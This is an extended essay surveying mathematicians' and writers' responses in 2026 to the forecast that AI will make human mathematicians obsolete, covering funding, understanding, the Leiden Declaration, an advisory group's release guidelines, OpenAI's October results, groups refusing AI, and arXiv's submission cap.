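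One prolific person unintentionally drove others out of a field. This is a close precedent for what Borretti expects AI to do to all of mathematics, and it supports his view that people stop when they think they have nothing to add. It also suggests that the damage depends on how well the leading person or machine explains its methods.

In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, explains why the profession rewarded theorems anyway. He says his second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove, and the hard part was finding definitions that made it easy to state. But his standing rose when he used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. Definitions are difficult to rank, whereas a hard theorem used to be reliable evidence that its author had had a new idea. So universities rewarded theorems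 and got understanding as well. AI breaks this arrangement because it can produce the theorem without anyone gaining any understanding.

He gives an example from Lean, where volunteers had been formalising Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest packings of balls in 8 and 24 dimensions for several years. The startup Math Inc built on their work and announced a finished version that was 200,000 lines long and very hard to reuse. Somebody still had to turn it into good library code, but the credit for being first was already taken. The selection objection was correct here that people were better at this work, which Borretti calls canonizing and which AI could not do, but they had lost much of their reason to do it.

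In April Bessis put AI's ability to do that job at barely above zero. He also described a nightmare in which, a year later, a company announced a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's even longer proof came after seven months, and Anthropic staff and Claude drastically shortened it within days. Shortening one proof is easier than building a library that suits hundreds of future ones, but the ability is clearly no longer near zero. Bessis thinks machines will probably surpass people eventually at every part of mathematical creativity, including this one.

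Others make the same case for understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of the work. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says mathematicians have essentially forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations, while Évariste Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every such equation. Galois found the reason in the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory also determines which particular equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots. For example, *x*⁵ − 2 = 0 can be, but *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 can't.

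If the product of mathematics is understanding, a proof that nobody follows doesn't provide it. Borretti doesn't dispute this in his answer to the understanding objection. He says AIs can use a result without waiting for people to understand it, whereas Thurston was writing about why people do mathematics at all.

A bigger difficulty for Thurston's followers is that understanding has to end up in a person's head but doesn't have to come from another person. Alex Kontorovich gave an example on a July panel, recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). A week after AI disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, people used ideas from the disproof to settle a separate problem about sums and products. If AI explains its results well enough, people can gain understanding without employing mathematicians to produce it. So the argument implies that mathematics will have an audience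 as long as people want to understand it, but not that it will remain a profession.

### Who would pay for understanding

Borretti could also reply that nobody will pay for understanding, and some of its defenders partly agree. Bessis expects students to leave mathematics and funding to run out, at least for some years. He also thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on AI calculations that brought fusion power closer, even if people took another century or two to understand them. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. Bessis therefore accepts Borretti's answer for mathematics that people want to use, but not for mathematics they want to understand, which seems the right distinction.

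The number theorist Michael Harris is less willing to compromise. In *Knowledge Collapse* (Boston Review, June 2026), he describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which ideas count only if everyone is free to share them, so understanding "can't be monetized". His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Computers had checked it so thoroughly that a proof would have made no commercial difference, but mathematicians still wanted one so they could understand why it was true. Harris took his title from a paper by Daron Acemoglu and other economists, in whose model heavy reliance on AI can destroy all human knowledge.

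Mathematicians in a gift economy would still need someone to pay them. But Harris writes in Boston Review that nine in ten of his department's grant proposals to the National Science Foundation this year had the word "understand" in the abstract. Applicants write what they think funders want to read, so this is some evidence that a public agency already sees itself as paying for understanding.

Employing mathematicians is also cheap. Braverman estimates that American universities have about 8,000 research mathematicians. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, or about $3.50 per American. A country can spend that much on understanding mathematics without the risk of going out of business that a firm would face.

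Governments can still decide not to spend the money. Harris says there are 200 fewer mathematics doctorates this year because of cuts to American graduate programmes. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Quanta Magazine panel that people were already using AI as a pretext for cutting budgets and jobs, and called it a Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism. If he is right, mathematicians could lose their posts before AI can do everything they do, because a minister or a dean believes that it can.

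Companies do pay for mathematical understanding when they need it to train AI. Harris received an offer of $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarise scientific papers. He regards this as alienated labour, because the firm owns whatever he produces. It is also a poor basis for a career, since each successful project leaves the next model less to learn from him.

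In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, one speaker suggests that AI could increase the use of mathematics so much that demand for human expertise grows, even though each task takes less labour. For example, if ten projects a year each need 100 hours of a mathematician's time, the total is 1,000 hours. If AI cuts this to 10 hours per project and 200 projects become worthwhile, the total rises to 2,000. But Borretti predicts that the hours per project will fall to zero, in which case the total would be zero however many projects there were.

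### An AI in Babylon

In *All the math we will not see*, Alessandro Della Corte (2026) doubts that anyone can extrapolate future mathematics from past mathematics. He imagines that people in Babylon had today's AI in 600 BC and trained it only on the mathematics of their time. He thinks hardly anyone would expect it to arrive at Archimedes' results on the equilibrium of paraboloids. An AI trained in London in 1550 would also have been unlikely to invent the abstract structures of the twentieth century. People took their problems from map-making, gambling and heat engines, and settled some disputes by taste or negotiation. He suspects that AI looks able to take over today's mathematics only because nobody can see what comes next.

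The comparison isn't quite fair to the machine, because no Babylonian mathematician could have produced Archimedes' results either. They took several centuries and many people, who kept adding to what they knew and running into new practical problems. A fairer test would let the Babylonian AI do the same. On the Quanta Magazine panel, Kontorovich mentioned a version of this test that he said Peter Sarnak has been popularising. An AI would get a proof checker but no library of human mathematics, to see whether it ever finds Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody knows whether it would, but Borretti predicts almost exactly this arrangement.

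Della Corte divides what goes into mathematics into existing work, stimulus from the outside world, and internal labour that nobody understands very well. An AI has read vastly more than any person but has almost no contact with the world. That is a fair description of a model working on a list of open problems, but it would be less true in the future Borretti describes, where AIs also do the science and engineering and would meet practical problems directly.

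Klainerman argues that AI systems improve at objectives people supply, such as predicting the next word or finding a proof, and asks what objective would have led to calculus or quantum mechanics. He is disputing a prediction by Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year and told the July congress that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proofs and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians.

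None of the prominent AI results since August has produced a theory that mathematicians have taken up, which supports Klainerman's view for now. But that is only four months, and theories take time to be recognised. Galois's main paper on equations, for example, wasn't published until 1846, 14 years after his death. The difficulty of writing down an objective for invention also doesn't show that only people can invent, because nobody gave Newton a score to maximise either.

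Della Corte changes his argument at the end by conceding that AI may one day propose new paradigms. He says the mathematics it creates "will be its own" and won't replace what people would have made. He worries that everyone will use the same few tools and the subject will lose its variety. Borretti's answer about taste doesn't address this, since an AI could have excellent taste and still crowd out everybody else's. However, a company could get some variety by training ten models in ten different ways. Only people can make the mathematics that people would have made, but they will be needed for this only if someone wants that mathematics for its own sake.

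### Concepts that suit human minds

Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in 2018, gives a more exact account of how human and machine mathematics might differ. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, he compares his own solution of an olympiad problem with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* stops changing once *n* is large enough.

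When *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, the numbers *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* are 36 and 1,026 at *n* = 5, and their greatest common divisor is 18. At *n* = 6 they are 68 and 4,098, and it is 2. Both numbers are multiples of 9 at *n* = 5, 11, 17 and so on, but not at *n* = 6, 12, 18 and so on, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant. The number 9 is *ab* + 1, and the same happens for every other pair except *a* = *b* = 1.

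Venkatesh found this by following a habit of number theorists, who often pick a prime and keep only the remainders on division by it. These remainders behave much like ordinary numbers, so school algebra still works on them. After some algebra he saw that the trouble came from primes that divide *ab* + 1. AlphaProof went directly to remainders on division by *ab* + 1, even though it often isn't prime and dividing one remainder by another can then fail. (With remainders on division by 9, for example, nothing times 3 gives 1.) Venkatesh concludes that arithmetic with a prime stands out in mathematics partly because it suits human psychology, since it saves memory and reuses what people learned at school.

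A machine with a different memory wouldn't necessarily use the same concepts as people. Venkatesh thinks automated reasoning could change the language of mathematics so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would barely understand each other. He offers this as a reason to make communication central to mathematics. It also supports Borretti's argument by adding a mechanism Borretti doesn't mention. An AI-built library could become unreadable, even if every proof in it were short, because nobody had chosen the concepts with people in mind.

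The essay gives a good example of why older ways of thinking are worth keeping. In the nineteenth century, Heinrich Weber used a set of functions that made hand calculation easy, but later mathematicians replaced them with a single, more elegant function. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, used Weber's unfashionable functions to solve a problem of Gauss about number systems with unique factorisation. Other mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. Venkatesh suspects its old-fashioned style was one reason.

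### Choosing by will

Venkatesh also quotes Edward Huntington, an American mathematician who wrote in 1937 that axioms fix the answer to a question but never require anyone to ask it. He wrote that the question comes from "the realm of human volition". Mark Braverman builds his guest post of 4 December on the same idea.

Braverman says most true theorems have no direct use, so their importance is whatever people assign to them. People are the reference point, he writes, and "not a runner being chased". If someone invented a way to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts for lowering its price the same day. He thinks mathematicians should likewise keep revising what they value as proofs become easier to produce. Borretti dismisses a different kind of goalpost-moving, the kind people use to deny that AI has achieved anything. Braverman accepts that it has, and says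 deciding what to care about next was always part of a mathematician's job.

Borretti's answer to the direction objection doesn't fully address this point. Better taste may help an AI predict what a line of research will produce, but it doesn't determine what would be good to produce.

Suppose a department can fund one of two programmes. The first would lead to ten useful theorems and one idea that changes how people think, and the second to three useful theorems and six such ideas. An AI might forecast all four numbers perfectly, but the choice also depends on how much an idea is worth, which forecasting can't settle. If an idea is worth one theorem, the first programme wins by 11 to 9. If it is worth two, the second wins by 15 to 12. The programmes are equally good if an idea is worth 1.4 theorems, and the second is better if it is worth more.

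An AI could learn to predict that value too, by studying what mathematicians have praised, and it might do so more consistently than a committee. But its predictions would be based on people's preferences, and Braverman says a community can be a credible reference point only if many of its members still do mathematics. Someone who hasn't thought hard about any theorem for twenty years probably has no settled view on how much an idea is worth.

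It is harder for Braverman to explain why mathematicians should be the ones to choose. *Math after AI* notes that universities now largely defer to them. This makes sense when nobody outside the field can judge the work. But a dean who could get an AI's assessment of every project in an afternoon might stop deferring, and would have as good a claim to choose as anyone, since the university is paying. People could therefore keep the right to choose even if mathematicians lost it.

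Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, draws a related distinction between two models of progress. In the first, mathematicians work through a checklist of famous problems. In the second, progress is open-ended and depends on what people want and experience. AI's successes this year were mostly problems on the checklist, and the second model leaves more room for the kind of choice Braverman describes.

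Braverman's second argument is about safety. Someone has to keep people in charge of machines that do most of the thinking, and he regards mathematically trained people throughout industry and government as one layer of defence. Borretti's point about competition explains why a single firm wouldn't pay for this, since it would bear the whole cost while everyone shared the benefit. Governments exist partly to fund such things, as they do armies. But Braverman gives no evidence that years of pure research make someone better at overseeing AI, and a shorter course in statistics and computing might do it more cheaply.

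*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) goes further and defines mathematics as a human practice. By that definition, a future in which machines do all the mathematics is as impossible as one in which people exist and machines do all the dancing. No AI result could refute the definition, but it doesn't protect anyone's job. The guide acknowledges that it could become virtually impossible for a person to pursue mathematical expertise at a professional level, which is most of what Borretti predicts.

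### Plans for a changed profession

Etingof and Gerovitch say mathematics has four functions: to discover fundamental truths, to form part of human culture, to provide tools and to train minds. They think people will still be needed for all four, though they concede AI may become better than people at choosing questions as well as answering them. Their case is strongest for culture, because they define it as irreducibly human. The cultural function could survive even if AI becomes the better interpreter, as Borretti predicts, but the loss of a community would threaten it.

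Some of their reasons are more practical. Donors have endowed many positions specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. A $4 million endowment that pays out 4% annually provides $160,000 a year for as long as it lasts, whether or not a machine is better at the work. Borretti's argument from competition doesn't apply to such a post, though the post would be a strange one if its holder had no students or colleagues.

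They also suggest new work, including "the big cleanup", in which mathematicians use AI to repair and formalise the existing literature. This work seems unlikely to need people for long, because Claude has already formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and Lean can automatically score attempts to find gaps in old proofs. Their plan for AI research labs, which would combine group discussion with careful use and checking of AI's output, is more promising if the labs are meant to train people. If they are meant to produce theorems, Borretti's answer to the direction objection applies.

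Etingof and Gerovitch propose more oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work for graduate students, as they do for hiring. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the old system no longer works because a thesis, which used to be reasonable evidence that its author was ready for independent research, might now be evidence of access to a good model instead. The paper proposes making graduate study an apprenticeship in looking after the discipline, with seminars, teaching, refereeing and AI-assisted exploration counting towards it.

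Journals are making this change more urgent. Matt Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI did. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) agrees with that policy but asks who will then assess the mathematicians. Hiring committees used to rely on where a candidate had published. If a department instead gave each of 400 applicants a two-hour oral exam with three examiners, it would need 2,400 hours of staff time, more than one person works in a year. It would have to shorten the list first, most likely by looking at papers or asking an AI.

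*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) concedes more than the others, accepting that AI is already better than the best people at proving and validating results. Publications would then exist mainly to help people understand mathematics, and a "Mathematical Universal Machine" would measure progress. Runge therefore keeps the study objection but gives up most of the selection objection, leaving that work to the machine.

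Jeremy Avigad, who directs a new institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the debate is too narrow. He complains in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) that language models proving famous conjectures have crowded out other uses of AI. Mathematicians could also use AI to search for objects with unusual properties, spot patterns in data or solve the equations of physics. He says companies have spent billions of dollars on theorem proving and far less on these other uses, and he doubts that anyone except mathematicians will develop them properly.

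He also denies that mathematicians are competing with AI, because a driver doesn't compete with a car. That comparison fits a mathematician who uses AI to get more done. But one whose employer only wanted the result is like a porter, who does compete with the van a customer could hire instead. Avigad sees this danger too. He says mathematics would lose much of its legitimacy if scientists, engineers and businesses stopped relying on it to understand what they do and asked ChatGPT instead. That is very close to Borretti's chain of AIs that do mathematics for other AIs, except that Avigad thinks mathematicians can prevent it.

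His main reason is that mathematical ideas reduce the work that reasoning takes. For example, a short program can multiply large numbers instantly, so nobody would have a language model work through every digit. Even a very powerful AI has to use its computing resources efficiently, so this is a good argument for mathematics, but it supports a need for mathematicians only if they are better than the AI at finding the shortcuts.

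Avigad takes some comfort from history. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel was so upset by the abstract style of Serge Lang's book on equations that he compared Lang to a pig in a beautiful garden. He feared mathematics would perish by the end of the century, but it flourished. However, Siegel was losing an argument to younger mathematicians, who took over his subject and trained students of their own. The precedent is therefore reassuring about changes of style, but it is little evidence of what would happen if AI took over the work from people.

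### Mathematicians who share the pessimism

In the hopeful story, people will appraise, present and appreciate the mathematics that AI finds. Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, rejected this story in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, about a month before Borretti did, and also called it a "cope". He argues that nobody will pay people to do this work. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach and referee, he says, but they expect good theorems in return. Perhaps they would keep a few of the old guard.

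Hampshire's main complaint is about discovery, not money. He thinks discovering something new gives mathematics its spiritual quality, and that even learning an old theorem means following another person's discovery. He imagines telling an author that they may never write again but are welcome to comment on other people's books. He also imagines a library that instantly completes any story an author begins, in a million ways, and publishes the best of them. He admits the author would probably still write, but asks why anyone should have to endure that.

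Hampshire and Borretti predict a similar loss for different reasons. Borretti thinks people will become discouraged because nobody will need or notice their work, while Hampshire would be discouraged by knowing that the proofs already existed or could be produced instantly. A group of friends who read one another's proofs could partly solve Borretti's problem but not Hampshire's. Both reasons played some part in Lee Sedol's retirement from Go.

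Being second matters less to other people. Janna Levin, a physicist who co-hosted the Quanta Magazine panel, recalled working out a black-hole solution of Einstein's equations that others had already found, and called it a great moment in her life. Vakil said a person can enjoy being the first human to see a lake even if a drone could have found it too. Nobody knows how many mathematicians would react like Levin rather than Hampshire. The reaction may depend on age, since Levin already had a career when she told the story.

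Her co-host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, expects much the same as Borretti. A week before the essay, he told the panel that AI would come to ask better questions than people and explain mathematics better than the best popular writers, and that any human advantage in taste would be short-lived. Vakil wanted evidence. He said AI can improve at anything for which it has enough examples, whereas students learn to handle situations nobody has met before. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer-winning novel within three years.

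Venkatesh took Strogatz's premise as given. He said that in graduate school he met people who were much better at mathematics than he would ever be, and that he was happy to spend his life on it anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people do mathematics only to be the best, but it doesn't address Hampshire's fear that nothing will be left for people to discover. Those stronger students left Venkatesh plenty to discover, and he went on to win a Fields Medal.

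Baker agrees with the pessimists about AI's ability but is still cautiously optimistic. He expects AI to soon be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematician. He thinks many mathematicians really value the illumination that comes with a new theorem or theory, the community, teaching, and their role as curators of a body of knowledge thousands of years old. He says AI threatens all of these, and that graduate students most need protection. He jokes that his search for a bright side may be a coping mechanism.

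His colleague Josephine Yu told him that she doesn't feel the same awe at mathematics produced by a machine, and that she wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs released by her favourite band. Her preference is about who did the work, so better AI wouldn't change it. Such a preference can keep concerts and seminars going if enough people share it, though Yu expects that many people would buy the album.

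Baker hopes that undergraduate classes will keep mathematicians employed, and expects teaching and exposition to matter more in a career. Now that AI tutors match human ones on basic material, that hope depends on people wanting a human teacher for other reasons. Baker also points out that, by Kurt Gödel's theorem, there will always be problems that even the best AI can't solve, but the theorem doesn't show that people could solve any of them.

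The mathematical philosopher Logan Graves, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks the era of human mathematicians may already be over. He expects them to become priests and then monks, but not researchers. This forecast is less bleak than it sounds, because monasteries have lasted for centuries on gifts, small farms and their members' devotion. It fits Borretti's prediction that very few people will carry on, but allows that those few could still keep a community alive.

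### What surveys and essays can show

These writers aren't a representative sample of mathematicians, because people with strong feelings are more likely to publish an essay and most of these writers have secure jobs. Baker says AI is a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage, while students and junior staff are understandably panicking. The writers also have a stake in the outcome. *Navigating the AI crisis* observes that employees of AI companies are heavily over-represented among those who announce the end of human mathematics, and mathematicians are just as over-represented among those who deny it. Their arguments aren't wrong for these reasons, but it would be pointless to count the essays on each side.

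A survey of researchers in theoretical computer science, a field that overlaps heavily with mathematics, could give a better count. Scott Aaronson advertises it in his introduction to Braverman's post. Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani want to know how FOCS, one of the field's two main conferences, should change now that AI proves theorems better than people. The survey was still open on 4 December, so there were no results yet. Because it is about running a conference and respondents choose to take part, it will be better evidence of what active members want than of what will happen to them.

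Experts have also underestimated AI's progress. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their combined estimate gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took less than three. The survey was careful, but it measured only what researchers believed at the time.

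Mathematicians know more about their own motives than about the future of AI, so a survey could ask whether they would carry on without pay or without readers. Even those answers might be wrong, as Borretti's would have been when he believed that writing code for pleasure would be enough for him.

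## Refusing or limiting AI in mathematics

Borretti ends *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* by saying that his forecast doesn't have to come true. "We can choose to obsolete ourselves, and we can choose not to," he writes. He calls AGI a devil's bargain that may speed up technical progress but would leave people, at best, as the pets of much more powerful entities. He doesn't explain who would make the choice, or how.

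Four weeks later, Borretti (2026) argued the point at length for superintelligence in general in *On Inevitability*. He thinks people who call superintelligence inevitable are mixing up two timescales. Almost anything will happen eventually, including human extinction, but that is no reason to bring it about now. He asks instead whether superintelligence is inevitable within some number of years, such as ten, and answers no.

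His main reason is that so few people could build it. He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars on small advances, hire each other's staff and have little political power to resist regulation. Only the United States and China are competing to build it, whereas even Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted nuclear weapons. Rich countries also already block many valuable things, such as nuclear power stations and new houses, because they care more about the risks than the benefits.

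The count of two companies is too low for mathematics, since Google DeepMind's agents have proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, but three or four would still be easy to find and regulate. The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than Borretti suggests, because he needs the leaders to stop. Most of the countries that gave up on the bomb didn't have one yet, while the leading powers kept theirs. A closer precedent is arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, which began limiting some weapons in 1972 but kept thousands.

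### When abstaining can pay

Borretti's conclusion seems to conflict with his answer to the understanding objection, which is that firms that keep people in the loop lose to firms that don't. The two are consistent if the choice is collective. Suppose two firms each make $10 million a year when both pay people to understand the mathematics they use. If only one stops, it makes $14 million and its rival makes $4 million. If both stop, they compete away the savings, suffer unforeseen accidents and make $8 million each. Each firm earns more by stopping, whatever its rival does, but both earn more if neither stops than if both do.

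A $5 million fine for stopping reverses this. If its rival hasn't stopped, a firm makes $9 million by stopping and $10 million by not stopping. If its rival has stopped, it makes $3 million by stopping and $4 million by not stopping. Both firms therefore keep their people. The fine works only if it applies to every serious rival, including those abroad, and an inspector can tell when a firm has stopped.

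Borretti thinks superintelligence is a different kind of game, because it would destroy whoever built it along with everyone else. Neither America nor China would then gain by cheating, so a deal is in both countries' interest. The deal works only if each government believes in the danger and thinks the other does too. A government that expects to control its superintelligence is in the same position as the two firms. By Borretti's own account, AI executives think they need to build it first and right, so the belief he relies on is far from universal.

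Mathematics is much more like the example of the two firms, because an AI that finds proofs doesn't ruin the company that uses it. But an agreement covering the few companies that build the models would remove the need to police every mathematics department. It would also come late, because models that can solve open problems are already on sale, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't withdraw them. At best, such a ban might hold AI at a level where people still have something to add.

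Borretti argues that if AI outcompetes people at every job, talk of protecting them with laws and institutions is "just shuffling the papers". He concludes that people must prevent anyone from building superintelligence. He may be right about political power in the very long run, but his argument doesn't rule out public funding for mathematicians.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had tried to agree on common rules before Borretti wrote. About 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 2 June. Michael Harris, one of the 16, wrote in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that the group's members had "extremely varied" relations to AI and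 had discussed several options for the declaration's scope.

The text reads like a compromise among such people. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, look for the human sources of an AI's ideas and take full responsibility for what they publish. It allows only people to be authors and lets each mathematician decide whether to use AI, although Alper and colleagues suggest that protecting the field's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Borretti argues that rivals won't accept such a delay.

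The authors also call on professional societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, oppose the use of papers as training data without consent, and support public laboratories that don't depend on industry for money. They want governments to regulate AI companies. They also want the companies to at least meet the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues, but admit that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, gave Scientific American an example of what they object to. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad results in 2024, more than a year before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

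The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. It had more than 130 signatories on publication day, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, and 2,616 by 19 June. They include the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, and Matt Baker's colleague Josephine Yu.

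In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman agrees with much of the declaration but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve mathematical culture than mathematical values. The authorship rule, for example, preserves the custom of putting human names on papers. But a person can sign and check a paper without ever having the idea behind it, so if the value at stake is understanding, the rule protects it only indirectly.

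OpenAI mentioned the signatories in its August announcement and expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's impact, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. OpenAI published full manuscripts and Lean files, which partly addresses the declaration's complaint about press releases issued without a paper. But it announced the results on its own website before any journal had reviewed them.

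Biologists reached a much stronger agreement in 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked laboratories to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Laboratories largely complied until the next year, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The biologists who agreed to stop were doing the experiments themselves, whereas most of the Leiden signatories do not control any AI systems.

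### The advisory group and OpenAI's October release

In September some mathematicians got a chance to advise OpenAI directly. According to Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, OpenAI responded to a critical open statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include the Fields Medalists Martin Hairer and Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil, and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

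On 21 September, the day the group went public, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* revealed that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received over 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, opens with a request that AI labs stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for labs that continue anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the result yet, the lab should follow a longer procedure and help pay for people to understand it. Existing nonprofits would decide how to spend the money, so that labs couldn't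 direct the work. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, notes that the group also wants fair access to the models, to keep science from splitting into ranks.

OpenAI released its October papers a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. It followed some parts much more closely than others.

| What AGMAI asked of AI labs | What OpenAI did in October |
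|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | Continued, and called such testing important for developing its tools |
| Deposit papers in a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| For every result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Published ten summaries of the reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
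| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Had complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results and promised more |
| Reveal how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on the problems it had attempted |
| Credit related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

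A week was too short to rewrite and formalise hundreds of papers. OpenAI could have waited, but AGMAI had asked labs to release significant results as soon as possible, so the advice conflicted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI did the opposite of what the one request that would have limited AI's work in mathematics called for.

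Granting the request for funding would do the most to give people work. If a specialist needed three months to digest and explain each of the 372 results, the work would take 93 person-years and cost about $14 million at $150,000 a year. That is slightly less than Willison's estimate of what OpenAI's September tokens would cost at public prices. OpenAI could easily afford it, and the money would employ the human students of AI mathematics whom Borretti expects to disappear. But the funding would be a gift that OpenAI could stop at any time.

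### Mathematicians who refuse

By the end of August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting calls from some mathematicians to avoid AI and AI companies altogether. Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", along with changes to hiring and promotion. AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), published on 12 September, announced an organisation for people who share these concerns. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. The association had 1,008 members on 21 October, of whom 654 did their research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

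The day after the October release, AHM (2026) called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," AHM wrote. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice. That fairly describes how OpenAI treated the request that opens the advice, but the advice also gives detailed instructions for labs that decline the request.

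Borretti's argument from competition is a problem for mathematicians who refuse AI as soon as they apply for jobs. Suppose one mathematician writes two papers a year by hand while a colleague writes six with Claude. After five years, the first has 10 papers and the colleague has 30. A committee that counts papers will hire the colleague, so refusers need the committee to change its rules. AHM has a working group on hiring partly for this reason. Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal to give more weight to talks and oral examinations would also help refusers.

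In *Math after AI*, Boaz Barak objects that a field can't ignore AI results it needs to cite. Since November, a number theorist who won't rely on Alpöge and Claude's proof has had to keep writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" above theorems that everyone else considers settled. Mathematicians can also rely on AI results indirectly, through other people's papers. If one paper in ten depends on an AI theorem, a paper that uses results from 20 others, chosen regardless of whether they depend on AI, has a 12% chance of avoiding AI entirely (0.9²⁰).

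This is a strong objection to total opposition, but it doesn't undermine AHM's promises, because members can cite an AI-generated theorem without using AI themselves.

The association might matter most as an answer to Borretti's forecast that the community of mathematicians will dissolve. People who have agreed to value human work can keep reading and citing it even if AI does better, provided there are enough of them. But the standard classification of mathematics has 63 main subjects, so 654 people average about ten per subject. Ten people may be enough for a seminar but probably not for a journal, and specialists within the same subject often can't follow one another's papers.

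### Limits on volume

Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers on the preprint server arXiv, usually before peer review. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv described the cap as a stopgap response to AI, introduced because monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

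Submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, Times Higher Education reported. That 4.4% increase is above the average of 2.9% a month that doubling in two years implies, so the totals show no sign that the cap slowed growth.

They don't show that it had no effect either. If 1,000 people had been posting four papers a month, the cap would have held back 2,000 of their papers, and October's total without it would have been about 44,000. To measure the effect, arXiv would have to publish how many people used to exceed the limit and what happened to their papers. Some of those people might have waited until November or let a co-author submit. The cap also doesn't hold back people who had never posted before and are now writing their first paper with AI help.

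Under the cap of two papers a month, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts. The cap didn't stop OpenAI from publishing them on GitHub. It limits how much of the moderators' time each submitter can use, and applies equally whether or not a paper contains a human idea.

### Rules about credit

Journals began making rules about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it wouldn't accept a language model as an author, because an author has to be accountable for the work, and the other large publishers adopted similar policies. *Science* also banned AI-generated text, but ten months later, in November 2023, it began allowing such text if authors disclosed it, while keeping the rule on authorship. If Matt Baker is right about the consensus among mathematics journals, they are unlikely to try a similar ban on AI-generated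 text.

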